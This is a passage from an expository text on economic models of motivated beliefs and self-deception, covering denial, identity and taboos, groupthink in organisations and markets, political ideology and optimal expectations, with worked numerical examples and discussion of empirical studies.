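If she is realistic, she makes no effort, receives φL in the end, and spends period 1 expecting it. If she denies the news, she may pay a direct cost m to distort her memory, and she then pays c for the effort. Her true final welfare will be θL + φL, but during the wait she gives probability r to the better outcome, θH + φH. Subtracting the first future from the second gives

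gain from denial = −m/β − δ[c − (δ+s)θL] + δsr[(θH − θL) + (φH − φL)]

The first term is the direct cost. The second is the loss from acting on a false belief, since effort costs c and returns only θL in the bad state. That return is weighted by δ+s because it counts both when it arrives and while she looks forward to it. The third is the comfort of denial, which depends on how much she cares about the future, how firmly she believes the good version, and how much better off she would be if it were true.

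The second term becomes a gain when c < (δ+s)θL < c/β, meaning that the effort is worthwhile even in the bad state but present bias would stop Self 1 from making it. Denial then motivates her as well as comforting her.

Comfort and motivation can also conflict. In *Identity, Dignity and Taboos*, Bénabou and Tirole (2011) contrast ambition with health. Dreaming of riches may help someone overcome procrastination and work harder. But someone who believes that she has good genes or exceptional driving skill has less reason to take precautions, and if she already tends to neglect them, the belief makes this worse. A theory based on motivation alone would predict that she exaggerates the danger.

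### A worked example

An inventor has to decide whether to spend 0.5 developing a product that will return 1 if demand is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. She initially thinks the two are equally likely, then receives a discouraging market report. Let β = δ = 1, so she has no present bias, and let s = 0.4. Denial has no direct cost, and for now she has no other stake in the outcome.

The loss from acting on a false belief is 0.5 − 1.4 × 0.2, or 0.22. The comfort is 0.4 × r × 0.8, or 0.32r. Her gain from denial is therefore

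−0.22 + 0.32r

If she is fully naive (χ = 0), r is 1 and the gain is 0.10, so she always denies bad news.

If she fully corrects for her memory (χ = 1), neither constant honesty nor constant denial can last. If she were always honest, a clear memory would be completely reliable, so she would gain the same 0.10 by denying bad news. If she always denied bad news, a clear memory would leave her belief at 50 percent, and she would lose 0.06 by denying it. She is indifferent between honesty and denial when r is 0.6875, which requires her to recall bad news about 55 percent of the time.

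The result is sensitive to s. With full correction and the other numbers unchanged, she is always realistic if s is below 0.3 and always in denial if s is above 0.5. Since s grows with the length of the wait, people should find it easier to be realistic about exam results due tomorrow than about a disease that may appear in twenty years.

The next table shows her average confidence in strong demand after each kind of report. A Bayesian with perfect memory would be 100 percent confident after good news and 0 percent confident after bad news.

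| Correction (χ) | Bad news recalled | Average belief after good news | Average belief after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 69% | 31% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 69% | 42% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

With full correction, her belief rises 19 points from her prior of 50 percent after good news and falls 19 points after bad news. At χ = 0.75, it still rises 19 points after good news but falls only 8 after bad news, so her updating is asymmetric. A fully naive person becomes certain that demand is strong, whatever the report contained.

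More generally, a person who sometimes denies bad news falls further short of the Bayesian response after bad news than after good news whenever χ is below q/(1−q). If good news is more common than bad (q above 0.5), this holds even for someone who corrects fully for her forgetting. When she remembers no bad news, she doubts her memory only a little because bad news is rare, so she is badly wrong when she has in fact forgotten some. A weaker response to bad news in an experiment therefore does not show that people are naive about their memories.

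### Why self-trust now encourages denial

In Bénabou and Tirole's first model, self-trust discouraged denial because it raised the risk of overconfidence. But self-trust makes denial more tempting for the inventor, whose gain from denial rises with r because a clear memory is more comforting when she can rely on it.

Honesty and denial can therefore each reinforce themselves in the first model, but each undermines itself in the emotional one. The inventor's 55 percent recall is the only equilibrium, and it is stable, because if Self 1 expected more honesty, Self 0 would deny more. The emotional model is easier to test because, with only one equilibrium, it makes a single prediction for a given person in a given situation.

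The contrast depends partly on how Bénabou sets up the decision. The inventor either invests 0.5 or doesn't, so once she is confident enough to invest, further confidence comforts her without increasing her losses. If she could invest more as her confidence grew, trusting her memory would also lead to larger mistakes, and the danger from the first model would return.

### Beliefs that follow sunk stakes

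Now suppose that the inventor also owns shares in her company that she can't sell, and that they will be worth 0.4 more if demand is strong. The gap in final welfare between the two states grows from 0.8 to 1.2, and her gain from denial becomes

−0.22 + 0.48r

Even if she always denies bad news and fully corrects for doing so, r is 0.5 and the gain is 0.02. Full denial is now the only equilibrium.

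In standard theory, the shares should not affect what she believes about demand. They should not affect her investment either, since their value is the same whether or not she invests. But they make the bad state more painful to think about. The table shows her recall for other stakes, with full correction throughout.

| Extra value of her shares if demand is strong | Bad news recalled |
|---|---|
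| −0.25 or lower (they gain from weak demand) | 100% |
| 0 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.3 or higher | 0% |

Based on the first row, one possible remedy is an asset that pays off in the bad state. It reduces the inventor's financial risk and, in this model, also makes her more honest with herself.

Bénabou calls these stakes-dependent beliefs. If she already holds k units of an asset with the same return θ as a new investment, each extra unit raises the gain from denial by

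δsr(θH − θL)

This is zero when s is zero. A person who distorted her beliefs only to get herself to work would have no reason to adjust them to a stake that her work couldn't affect, so researchers can use such stakes to tell the emotional motive from the motivational one.

Observational data are a poor test of the prediction. Homeowners may expect house prices to rise because they own houses, but people who expected prices to rise were also more likely to buy. Experimenters have assigned stakes at random to separate the two explanations.

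### Escalating commitment

Stakes-dependent beliefs can reinforce themselves. Someone with a large stake in a project denies bad news about it and so invests more. Her larger stake then gives her more reason to deny the next piece of bad news.

The inventor's shares, which are worth 0.4 more in a strong market, are equivalent to half a unit of her new product. With that stake, she will always hide bad news if the new investment costs no more than 0.52. If she makes the investment, she will hold one and a half units, worth 1.2 more in a strong market. If she then faced another investment like the first, she would always hide bad news at any cost up to 0.68, even though the investment would return only 0.2 in a weak market.

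Psychologists call this escalating commitment. Bénabou and Tirole mention managers and farmers who keep putting money into a failing business, and people who define themselves by their work, culture or religion. Each step may be the best choice given what the person believes at the time, but the whole sequence can leave her worse off.

Escalating commitment resembles the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people continue with something because they have already paid for it. But Bénabou's explanation does not cover every case of the fallacy. In Richard Thaler's example, a man pays for a ticket to a basketball game 60 miles away. He drives there through a snowstorm, although he would have stayed home if the ticket had been free. In Bénabou's framework the price shouldn't matter, because a person's stake in an asset is what it will be worth, and a ticket is worth the same whether or not its owner paid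 for it.

Eyster, Li and Ridout (2021), in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, offer a different explanation. They assume that people want their past choices to look right, and that they adopt whatever reasonable preferences will achieve this. A person maximises

(1−γ) × true utility + γ × rationalisation utility

Rationalisation utility measures how far the agent's whole course of action falls short of the best one available, judged in hindsight by the preferences he has adopted. It is never positive, and γ is the weight he puts on it.

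Suppose the game is truly worth 180 to the man, the drive through the snow is worth −200, and the ticket cost 100. He ends up with −120 if he goes and −100 if he stays at home, so he should stay. But if he stays, he has wasted 100 however much he values the game, and his total utility is −100. If he goes and persuades himself that the game is worth at least 300 to him, buying the ticket seems like the right decision. His rationalisation utility is then zero and his total utility is −120(1−γ), so he goes if γ is above 1/6.

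This account requires a past choice that turned out to be a mistake. If the man had received the ticket as a gift and lost $100 to an unexpected heating bill, he would have nothing to justify and would stay at home. The account also requires a plausible excuse. He would not exercise a financial option at a further loss, because no reasonable preference favors less money over more.

An asset that someone inherits or receives by chance could therefore distort beliefs in Bénabou's model but not in that of Eyster and colleagues. Experiments that assign stakes at random can provide evidence for Bénabou's model, but they leave the other largely untested. Real cases can be hard to classify. Eyster and colleagues cite a senior Irish Republican Army leader who said in 1978 that the campaign had achieved virtually nothing, but that giving up would mean admitting that its dead had died for nothing.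 His remark fits their explanation better than Bénabou's because he acknowledged the bad news instead of denying it.

### Learning about oneself from one's own acts

So far the person has distorted her beliefs by losing information, but she can also do so by producing it, which is called self-signalling. In an experiment by the psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, subjects held their hands in very cold water. They kept their hands in longer if they had been led to think that tolerating the cold was a sign of a healthy heart, and took them out sooner if they had been led to think the opposite, although neither response could change the condition of their hearts.

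If people always knew their own motives, they could learn nothing about them from watching themselves. There are two proposed explanations for how people can still learn from their own actions. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec divide the person into two simultaneous selves, one that acts and one that judges. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, instead rely on memory. People remember what they did better than why they did it or how strongly they were tempted, so they later use their actions as evidence of what kind of person they are.

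Bénabou and Tirole first used this idea to explain how people keep promises to themselves. A dieter who eats a dessert may conclude that she has no willpower and abandon her diet. Her fear of this conclusion helps her refuse the dessert, even though nobody else is enforcing her diet.

The same fear can make people too strict. In the model, a person who is unsure of her willpower may treat every small decision as a test of it, particularly if she can't easily check her own excuses later. Bénabou and Tirole suggest this could contribute to miserliness and workaholism. They also describe an experiment by Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson in which about a quarter of subjects chose a luxury such as a massage over a cash prize of equal or greater value. These subjects said they would have felt obliged to spend the cash on something useful, like rent.

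### Investing in an identity

In *Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011), Bénabou and Tirole extend self-signalling from willpower to values in general. They define a person's identity as her belief about what she deeply cares about. She has only occasional access to her true values and otherwise infers them from her past actions. She therefore has a reason to do things that will later reassure her about her values.

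Suppose a man who has moved abroad has to decide whether to help organise a festival from his home country. If he cares deeply about his home culture, helping lowers his utility by only 0.05, because he enjoys most of the work. If he doesn't, the loss is 0.3. He knows now how he feels, but in a year he will have only a 50 percent chance of remembering. If he has forgotten, he will have to judge from whether he helped. He has put much of his life into this culture, so being sure that he cares about it would be worth 0.8 more to him than being sure that he doesn't. Helping can therefore give him up to 0.4 in expected reassurance.

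How many people like him help depends on the strength of their identity, meaning how confident they would be that they care if they had no other evidence.

| Initial strength of identity | People who help |
|---|---|
| 30% | 40% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 80% | 100% |
| 90% | 0% |

In the first two rows, everyone who cares helps, and so do some who don't. The more of these there are, the less helping proves, and they stop joining in once it implies only a 75 percent chance of caring. The reassurance is then worth 0.3, which is exactly what helping costs them. At 80 percent everyone helps, because staying away would be a clear sign of not caring. At 90 percent people are secure enough not to bother, since helping could raise their confidence by only 10 points, and this is worth less than even the lower cost. (Everyone helping would also be an equilibrium at 90 percent, but Bénabou and Tirole assume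 that people settle on the pattern that is better for them.)

These people use Bayes' rule and know they might be acting to reassure themselves. Their acts are still informative because helping is easier for those who care. Self-signalling can therefore work even when people aren't naive, though it becomes less convincing as more people do it.

People should invest more in an identity when they have little other evidence about their values. If the man had only a 25 percent chance of remembering how he felt, helping could give him reassurance worth up to 0.6. Sixty percent of people would help when their identity was at 30 percent, and everyone would help at 60, 80 or 90 percent. Bénabou and Tirole expect this among recent immigrants, religious converts and adolescents, who are in unfamiliar situations and don't yet know what they will come to value.

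A larger stake has the same effect. If being sure that he cared were worth 1.2 to the man instead of 0.8, with his memory as it was, the possible reassurance would again be 0.6. So people who have already given a lot to a career or a faith have more reason to keep proving that it matters to them, which is another way commitment can escalate.

**Challenged identities.** The table also implies that a challenge to an identity can have opposite effects. If it reduces the identity's strength from 90 to 80 percent, people who were doing nothing will all act to affirm it. If it reduces the strength from 60 to 30 percent, the share who help falls from 80 to 40 percent. Bénabou and Tirole give the reaction to the Danish cartoons of Muhammad as an example of the first response. They also see this response in experiments where people who have just done something wrong become more willing to help others,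 apparently to restore their view of themselves as good.

Support for a weak identity should have the opposite effect and lead people to invest more. This could explain the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

In the model, a challenge to an identity can either increase or reduce investment in it, so a researcher can test the model only by measuring how strong the identity is before the challenge. If the researcher infers its strength from the reaction, the model will fit any result.

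**Ostracism.** People also learn about their own values from others who resemble them. When a member of a group breaks one of its norms, the others may question their own commitment. The working-paper version of Bénabou and Tirole's *Identity, Dignity, and Taboos* predicts that a group with a strong identity will exclude or harass the offender, while in a group whose identity was already weak the violation will further damage morale. Punishing the offender requires a sacrifice, so it can reassure members of their commitment, as helping with the festival does. This motive differs from deterrence, which would give a group at least as much reason to punish when its norms were weak.

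### Taboos

Most societies treat some things as priceless, including life, freedom, friendship and faith, and many ban markets in goods such as human organs. This conflicts with economists' usual assumption that people would give up anything for a high enough price. People often object even to discussing a price. The decision maker in a standard economic model would have no reason to object, because she could hear an offer and turn it down.

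Suppose a woman could find out how much someone would pay her to betray a friend. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, she will later draw conclusions about herself from whether she looked at the offer. Knowing the price is worth 0.2 to a person who might accept and nothing to a person who never would. As in the festival example, being sure of her loyalty is worth 0.8 to her, and she has a 50 percent chance of forgetting her true feelings. If neither kind of person looks, she can go on thinking that she is 80 percent likely to be loyal. If she looks, she will later take this as a sign that she was willing to consider the offer, and will lose 0.32 in expected comfort. That is more than the 0.2 she could gain, so she refuses to look, whether or not she is loyal.

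If she were initially only 30 percent confident of her loyalty, she would have just 0.12 to lose. Some people in her position would look, so the taboo holds only while people think well enough of themselves to have something to lose. The model also implies that people will look more readily when they have an innocent reason. For example, a safety regulator who has to put a monetary value on a human life learns little about her own values from doing so.

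A taboo may protect a true belief. A loyal friend and a disloyal one both refuse to look at an offer, so neither an observer nor the friends themselves can tell from the refusal which of them would have accepted. People can also refuse for reasons unrelated to self-image, such as a fear that open organ markets would put pressure on the poor.

Pride can prevent ordinary bargains in a similar way. Bénabou and Tirole argue that people may reject an offer as insulting, even when both sides have the same information and would benefit from a deal, because accepting would mean admitting that they are worth no more. They see signs of this in Truman Bewley's interviews about why firms rarely cut wages in recessions. One interviewee said that cutting pay for everyone except the best performers would cause a serious morale problem, because every employee thought they were among the best.

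## Shared denial in organisations, markets and electorates

People often receive bad news together. Colleagues see the same test results, investors read the same reports on house prices, and voters live through the same recession. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) asks when one person's denial makes those around her more likely to deny the news too. The term comes from the psychologist Irving Janis, who used it in 1972 for the collective self-deception he saw behind policy disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion.

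Bénabou's explanation of shared denial builds on the emotional model, in which a person with more to lose in the bad state has more reason to deny it. In a group, how much she stands to lose depends partly on other people's actions, which in turn depend on their beliefs.

### A team with a common project

Suppose the staff of a small company are preparing to launch a new battery. They all see the same safety tests, which are good with probability q. Each then decides whether to carry on with the launch (e = 1) at a cost of c, or to stop (e = 0). Each person's final payoff is

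θ[αe + (1−α)ē]

Here ē is the average choice of her colleagues, and α is the share of her payoff that depends on her own choice. The return θ is θH if the battery is sound and θL if it is faulty. Stopping is worth zero, so a negative θL means that carrying on does damage, for example through fires and lawsuits.

The colleagues' part of this payoff is something she cannot change, like the inventor's unsaleable shares. If the battery is sound, everyone carries on and her colleagues add (1−α)θH to her payoff. If it is faulty, only those in denial carry on. Calling their share D, they add (1−α)θL × D. The gap between the two is

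(1−α)(θH − DθL)

If θL is negative, the gap grows as more colleagues deny the news, because their persistence makes the bad state worse and more painful to admit. If θL is positive, their persistence helps her, so the gap shrinks and the truth becomes easier to accept. Denial therefore spreads when it harms other people and limits itself when it helps them. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

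In this model, the staff's beliefs are linked only because each person's mistakes affect the others' welfare. The staff don't learn from one another, since they all saw the same tests, and one person's work doesn't become more productive when others work.

### When realism and denial can both last

As before, s is the weight on anticipatory utility and r is how far a person trusts a clear memory. Suppose she corrects fully for her selective memory. After bad tests, the comfort of denial depends on her colleagues, but her loss from acting on a false belief does not, because it comes from her own work.

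If everyone is realistic, r is 1 and the comfort is s(θH − αθL). If everyone is in denial, the imagined gain is larger, at θH − θL, but a clear memory now proves nothing, so r is only q. The comfort is then sq(θH − θL). Both patterns can sustain themselves only if the comfort is greater in the group that denies. Rearranging gives Bénabou's condition:

(1−q)(θH − θL) < (1−α)(−θL)

The right side is the harm other people's denial does to her. The left side reflects how habitual denial makes good news less credible.

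Let α = 0.4, θH = 1 and θL = −1. If the probability of good news, q, is 0.9, the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.6, so the condition holds. If q is 0.6, the left side rises to 0.8 and the condition fails. The threshold is q = 0.7.

The next table adds an effort cost of 0.05 and sets s at 0.4, with no discounting and no direct cost of denial.

| Probability of good news (q) | What everyone does with bad news | Comfort of denial | Loss from acting on it | Gain from denial |
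|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Records it | 0.56 | 0.61 | −0.05 |
| 0.9 | Denies it | 0.72 | 0.61 | +0.11 |
| 0.6 | Records it | 0.56 | 0.61 | −0.05 |
| 0.6 | Denies it | 0.48 | 0.61 | −0.13 |

At q = 0.9, both realism and denial persist once established, even in groups with identical members and test results. At q = 0.6, only realism persists. A group member working alone (α = 1) would always face the facts, because denial would leave her 0.65 worse off.

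The condition guarantees only that both patterns are possible for some values of s, which run from about 0.32 to 0.45 when q = 0.9. People who care less about the future, with s below this range, are always realistic, and those with s above it are never fully realistic.

The condition is easier to meet when people share a common fate, which means that α is low and they depend heavily on one another and cannot easily leave. Bénabou mentions company pensions, specialised skills and professional reputations as ties that bind people to a group.

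**Rare disasters.** The condition for shared denial is also easier to meet when bad news is unlikely but very bad. Rarity matters because people who seldom have bad news to hide from themselves can still largely trust a memory that contains none. An example is a project that usually makes a modest profit but occasionally ruins everyone involved.

A worse disaster can also discourage denial, because it makes a person's own mistakes more damaging. If θL were −2 in the example, the gain from joining a group in denial would fall from 0.11 to −0.09, and the group would accept the bad news. Bénabou shows that a worse disaster can instead encourage denial when people's outcomes depend closely enough on one another.

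The argument also holds without selective memory, in a second version of the model where people remember everything but prefer to learn about unavoidable risks later. If uninformed colleagues will make a bad outcome worse, finding out what is coming becomes more frightening. Someone who would otherwise want to know may then choose not to, and her own uninformed choices add to the risks others face.

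### Leaders and followers

A manager's denial can harm his workers more than theirs harms him. A worker may lose her job because her manager ignored a warning, while the manager loses little if the worker puts in too much effort. When the difference is large enough, the manager's way of handling bad news depends only on his own preferences, and the workers adopt it. Their denial is sincere, because his makes the bad state worse for them and so harder to face. A realistic manager makes the bad state less frightening, which makes his workers more realistic.

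According to passages that Bénabou and Tirole quote from the official inquiries into the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle accidents, NASA's managers resisted new information and its engineers came to treat worsening anomalies as normal. But people may also keep quiet because they fear their boss, without believing the official optimism. Bénabou replies that such people would act on their real beliefs when nobody is watching. Yet Enron's employees held on average 58 percent of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never moved it, although they could have at nearly any point.

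This evidence is suggestive at best. Investigators study organisations after disasters, so the cases leave out groups that were just as optimistic and turned out to be right. Employees may also hold their company's shares out of loyalty.

### Why groups punish the truth-tellers they would have wanted

Suppose the staff of the battery company with q = 0.9 have settled into denial. Before the tests, would they have preferred a rule that guaranteed realism?

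If the battery is faulty, denial leaves each of them 0.73 worse off than realism would. Even when the battery is sound, each is 0.08 worse off, because they cannot be sure that the good results were real. The average loss, weighted by the probability of each case, is 0.145. Each should therefore be willing to pay up to that amount for a whistle-blower scheme or an independent safety officer, if it made them face the facts.

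Now suppose that the tests were bad, everyone has denied it, and the work is finished. A colleague brings up the fault again. The others expect a payoff of 0.8, but if they listen they will expect −1. At s = 0.4, listening would lower each one's anticipatory utility by 0.72, and it is too late for the information to improve anything, so they will refuse to listen or punish her for speaking.

Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. He argues that it is a reason for protections such as free speech and an independent press, which a group must establish before it needs them. These protections also discourage denial from the start, because people gain less from hiding bad news that is likely to resurface.

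If the dissenter speaks before the work is done, the staff in this example would benefit from listening, since they could still stop. But they would have to change course together, and they may suspect her motives. If s were much higher, above about 1.3, they would rather not know even at this stage.

Shared optimism can also be valuable. Suppose instead that θL is 0.3 and the effort cost is 0.2, as in a team whose members help one another even when the project is going badly. Someone who knows the bad news will not work, because her own share of the benefit is only 0.17 (counting anticipation). The whole team's benefit from each person's work is 0.42, so they would all do better if everyone ignored the news. But in this case other people's optimism makes each person more willing to be realistic. The model therefore predicts too little denial in some groups that would benefit from it, as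 well as too much in groups that it harms.

### Bubbles and crashes

When investors in a market ignore bad news and keep buying or building, they lower the asset's eventual price. This makes following them a worse mistake, which seems likely to keep denial from spreading. But it also means that investors who already own the asset have more to lose, which gives them more reason to deny the news.

Suppose a developer owns ten unfinished flats, which she cannot yet sell, and can build one more for 0.8. Each flat will be worth 1 if demand is strong. If demand is weak, each will be worth 0.5 if developers stop building now, but only 0.1 if they all continue. So if demand is weak and the others continue, she loses 0.7 on an eleventh flat instead of 0.3, and her first ten are worth 9 less than they would be under strong demand, instead of 5 less.

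Suppose q is 0.95, s is 0.14 and ignoring the news has a direct cost of 0.6. Denial would then leave a developer 0.06 worse off if the others were realistic and 0.03 better off if they were all in denial. The market could therefore either slow down in time or keep building until it crashed. Without the direct cost, the two patterns could not both be possible at these prices. Contagion is therefore harder to produce in this market than in the battery company, and it requires large existing holdings that owners cannot easily sell.

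In other models of bubbles, investors need not deceive themselves. They may copy one another because each thinks the others know something, or they may buy an overpriced asset hoping to sell it before the crash. If investors are copying one another, making the information public should help, but in Bénabou's model everyone already has it. He cites research by Christopher Foote and colleagues on the American housing boom, which found that banks' analysts understood fairly well what a fall in house prices would do to mortgage-backed securities, but gave such a fall a very low probability even after prices had begun to drop nationwide.

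### What Wall Street's own houses reveal

The people who packaged mortgages into securities before the 2008 crisis may have known that the boom would end badly and sold the securities anyway because their pay rewarded it, or they may have shared the optimism. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tried to distinguish between these explanations by studying what such people did with their own homes, where they had every reason to use what they knew.

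They sampled 400 mid-level managers, such as traders and vice-presidents, from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006. They compared these managers with 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers outside real estate law, matching the lawyers to the managers by age and place of work. Public records showed when each person bought and sold homes.

If the managers had foreseen the crash, they should have sold homes in 2004–2006 or at least avoided buying. Cheng and colleagues focused on second homes and moves to more expensive homes, since people often buy a first home for family reasons, whatever they expect prices to do.

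| | Securitisation managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second or more expensive homes bought in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Homes sold without a replacement in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Homes sold without a replacement in 2008, per 100 homeowners | 6.1 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Effect of trading on returns, 2000–2010 (percentage points) | −3.8 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

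The last row compares each group's returns with what its members would have earned by keeping the homes they owned in 2000. After adjusting for age, Cheng and colleagues found that the managers' trading did 2.7 points worse than the analysts'. The gap with the lawyers was 1.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. Similarly, the managers' extra purchases in 2005 were statistically significant only when compared with the analysts'.

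These results count against the idea that the typical manager knew what was coming. Managers in southern California, where the bubble was larger, were if anything more eager to buy than those in New York. Managers who sold mortgage securities did worse with their own homes than managers who invested in the securities, although critics most suspected the sellers of knowing what was coming.

However, the study does not show that the managers were in denial, still less that they caught it from one another. Several other explanations remain:

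- **An honest mistake.** Cheng and colleagues accept that someone who reasoned well from all the available information might have missed the bubble. They did not measure what the managers believed or what a Bayesian would have concluded from the same evidence.
- **Higher incomes.** The average income of managers who bought homes was $92,000 higher in the boom than in the years before it, compared with a rise of $58,000 for the analysts. Managers did not buy more cautiously relative to income, so they may have expected their high pay to last. That could itself be wishful thinking, or an ordinary error.
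- **Self-selection.** People who were already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to go into the mortgage business.
- **Hidden hedges.** The managers could have bet against housing in ways that property records do not show, though such bets were difficult and expensive for individuals.

In his 2015 lecture, Bénabou presents the study as good evidence for escalating commitment and groupthink, and describes the managers as slow to sell once prices began to fall. The published figures do not support that description. The managers were slow to sell in 2005, but in 2007–2009 they sold somewhat more often than both comparison groups, apparently in large part because of job losses.

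A preliminary version of *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2012) compared the managers with real estate lawyers and found that the lawyers did better. This suggests that some people close to the housing market avoided the managers' mistakes. But the two groups differed in more than their stake in the boom, so the comparison doesn't isolate motivated belief. A better test of contagion would follow people whose colleagues' exposure to housing differed by chance.

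### Just-world beliefs and taxes

A voter's error about economic policy harms her very little, because her vote is unlikely to decide an election. Political beliefs should therefore be easy to distort. But the distortions affect policy only if many voters err in the same direction. Bénabou and Tirole's *Belief in a Just World and Redistributive Politics* (2006) gives one reason why they might.

According to the World Values Survey, 60 percent of Americans believe that effort is the key to success in life, compared with an average of 30 percent in Western Europe. Bénabou and Tirole report that these national differences are closely related to how much each country spends on social programmes, but unrelated to actual social mobility or how hard poor people work.

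In the 2006 model, believing that effort pays helps people overcome present bias. Suppose that hard work has a cost of 0.5 and actually raises a person's income by 1. If she gives future income 0.6 of its full weight (β = 0.6), she will work only if she expects to keep at least 0.83. At a tax rate of 20 percent, she keeps 0.8. The work is worth doing, but she will put it off unless she believes that effort pays slightly better than it does. She therefore has a reason to hold that belief and teach it to her children. At a tax rate of 60 percent, she keeps 0.4, which is less than the cost of the work, so an exaggerated belief in effort would only lead her to work when it isn't worthwhile.

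Beliefs also affect taxes, because voters who think people generally get what they deserve see less reason to redistribute income and so vote for lower taxes. Two otherwise identical countries can therefore settle into different equilibria. In what Bénabou and Tirole call the "American Dream" equilibrium, taxes are low, people believe strongly that effort is rewarded, and they work more. In the "Euro-pessimistic" equilibrium, taxes are high, people are more cynical about effort, and total income is lower, but people are less inclined to dismiss the poor as lazy.

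An experiment by Frank, Wertenbroch and Maddux supports the link from beliefs to policy. Among MBA students from 30 countries, those who put more weight on effort were less keen to redistribute earnings from a task. Reminding students of just-world ideas also changed which pay system they chose for the group. The experiment did not test the other link, from taxes to beliefs, and the survey figures cannot settle it, because respondents in a high-tax country may reasonably say effort makes less difference to how well they live.

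Bénabou's *Ideology* (2008) reaches a similar result, but with people holding beliefs for comfort rather than motivation. People who expect to rely on a large public sector want to believe that it works well, and this belief makes them more willing to vote for one. People who expect to buy their own health insurance would rather believe in markets. A country can end up with a large state and too much faith in government, a small state and too much faith in markets, or voters who recognise the failings of both.

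Bénabou motivates the model with a 2005 poll that asked people in twenty countries whether the free market is the best system for the future. In the United States 71 percent agreed, compared with 65 percent in Germany and 36 percent in France. France and Germany have similar economies, so he argues that facts alone can't explain the difference. But schooling, national history or the media could also produce lasting disagreement, even among people with no preference about what to believe.

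Bénabou and Tirole also describe work by Yves Le Yaouanq that adds differences in political preferences and lets people choose whom they talk to. In his model, people with the most extreme preferences are the most prone to denial, and people form networks with others who share their politics. This makes collective bias and polarisation more likely. Like-minded networks are therefore partly a result of motivated belief and may also be a cause of it.

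### Other people as suppliers of wanted beliefs

Politicians, advertisers and friends can make it easier for people to deceive themselves by telling them what they want to hear.

In a 2014 model by Raphaël Levy, voters receive signals about whether the country needs a painful reform, and they would prefer to think it doesn't. They also don't know whether the politician in office shares their interests or would rather avoid the trouble of reform. If voters remember the bad news, a politician who does nothing looks lazy or captured by lobbyists and risks losing office, so he carries out the reform, an outcome Levy calls "Realpolitik".

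If voters forget the bad news, the politician can safely do nothing. Voters who expect no reform then have more reason to forget the news, because if it is true, their future will be worse without reform. Levy calls this equilibrium "Soothing Politics". It works much like the battery company example, except that the harm comes from a politician who may fully understand the problem.

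## Models in which people choose their beliefs at a cost

In the models described so far, a person comes to hold a comforting belief by losing, avoiding or manufacturing evidence. Another group of models leaves out that step and treats each person as if she chose the belief that best balances comfort against the losses from being wrong.

George Akerlof and William Dickens published an early model of belief choice in 1982, in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance*. They assumed that people prefer some beliefs to others and have some control over which they hold. Eliaz and Spiegler wrote in *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources* (2006) that it was probably the first economic model to make beliefs part of what people care about.

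Their example is a worker in a dangerous industry. Fear of accidents is unpleasant, so once she has taken the job she plays down the danger. As a result, she may not buy safety equipment if it later becomes available. She foresees this when she accepts the job.

Suppose a worker faces a true accident risk of 10 percent a year, and an accident would cost her 100. She works the first year without protection. At the start of the second, she can pay 6 for equipment that removes the risk, and she will do so only if she believes the risk is at least 6 percent. During the first year, she suffers fear equivalent to a loss of 0.5 for each percentage point of risk she believes in.

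| Believed risk | Fear in the first year | Equipment or expected accident loss in the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the truth) | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 6% | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Her best belief is 6 percent, the lowest that will still get her to buy the equipment. If fear lowered her welfare by 0.8 for each percentage point of risk she believed in, she would do better to believe that the job was completely safe and not buy the equipment. The model also gives an argument for making safety equipment compulsory, because if she had to buy it, she could believe that the job was safe at a total cost of only 6.

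### Optimal expectations

In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), Brunnermeier and Parker turned this idea into a general theory. They assume that people have anticipatory utility and hold the beliefs that maximise their average happiness over their whole lives. With one decision now and one outcome later, the quantity to maximise is

W = ½ Ê[u(a)] + ½ E[u(a)]

Here Ê is the average under the person's own beliefs, E is the average under the true probabilities, and a is the action that looks best to her. The first half is her anticipatory utility, and the second is what she will get on average.

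In this model, a person holds the beliefs that serve her best given the true probabilities, but she is unaware of this calculation and acts on her own beliefs. She starts life with these beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule. Her probabilities must add up to one, and she can't believe in something impossible. For example, she can't expect to win a lottery without a ticket, but if she has one, she can be certain that it will win.

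Being wrong matters only when it leads to a worse decision. Unlike in Bénabou and Tirole's first model, optimism does not help people work harder. The standard version of optimal expectations has no present bias, so a person with accurate beliefs would already act in her own best interests, and any change in her behaviour makes her decisions worse.

### Why a little optimism costs almost nothing

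Suppose a woman is making ice creams to sell at a festival. If it is sunny, she will sell them all at 1 each, and if it rains, she will sell none. Making x thousand ice creams costs 500x². Her expected profit is highest if she makes 1,000 times the probability of sunshine, so if she correctly puts that probability at 60 percent, she will make 600.

Brunnermeier and Parker give anticipation and outcomes equal weight in their two-period examples, though an earlier version of their paper allowed the weights to differ. The table compares what a person gains and loses from being too optimistic if anticipation has a quarter of the weight of the real outcome.

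| Believed chance of sunshine | Gain from pleasant anticipation | Loss from making too much | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 1.5 | 0.05 | 1.46 |
| 70% | 16.3 | 5 | 11.3 |
| 80% | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| 90% | 56.3 | 45 | 11.3 |
| 100% | 80 | 80 | 0 |

At 61 percent the gain is about 30 times the loss, because her expected profit peaks at 600 ice creams, and near a peak a small change in quantity makes hardly any difference. Economists call this the envelope argument. When the error is small, the gain is first-order, or roughly proportional to the error, while the loss is second-order, or proportional to the error's square. Doubling the error from 10 points to 20 therefore raises the loss from 5 to 20. Her best belief is 80 percent, where one more point of optimism would add as much to the loss as to the gain.

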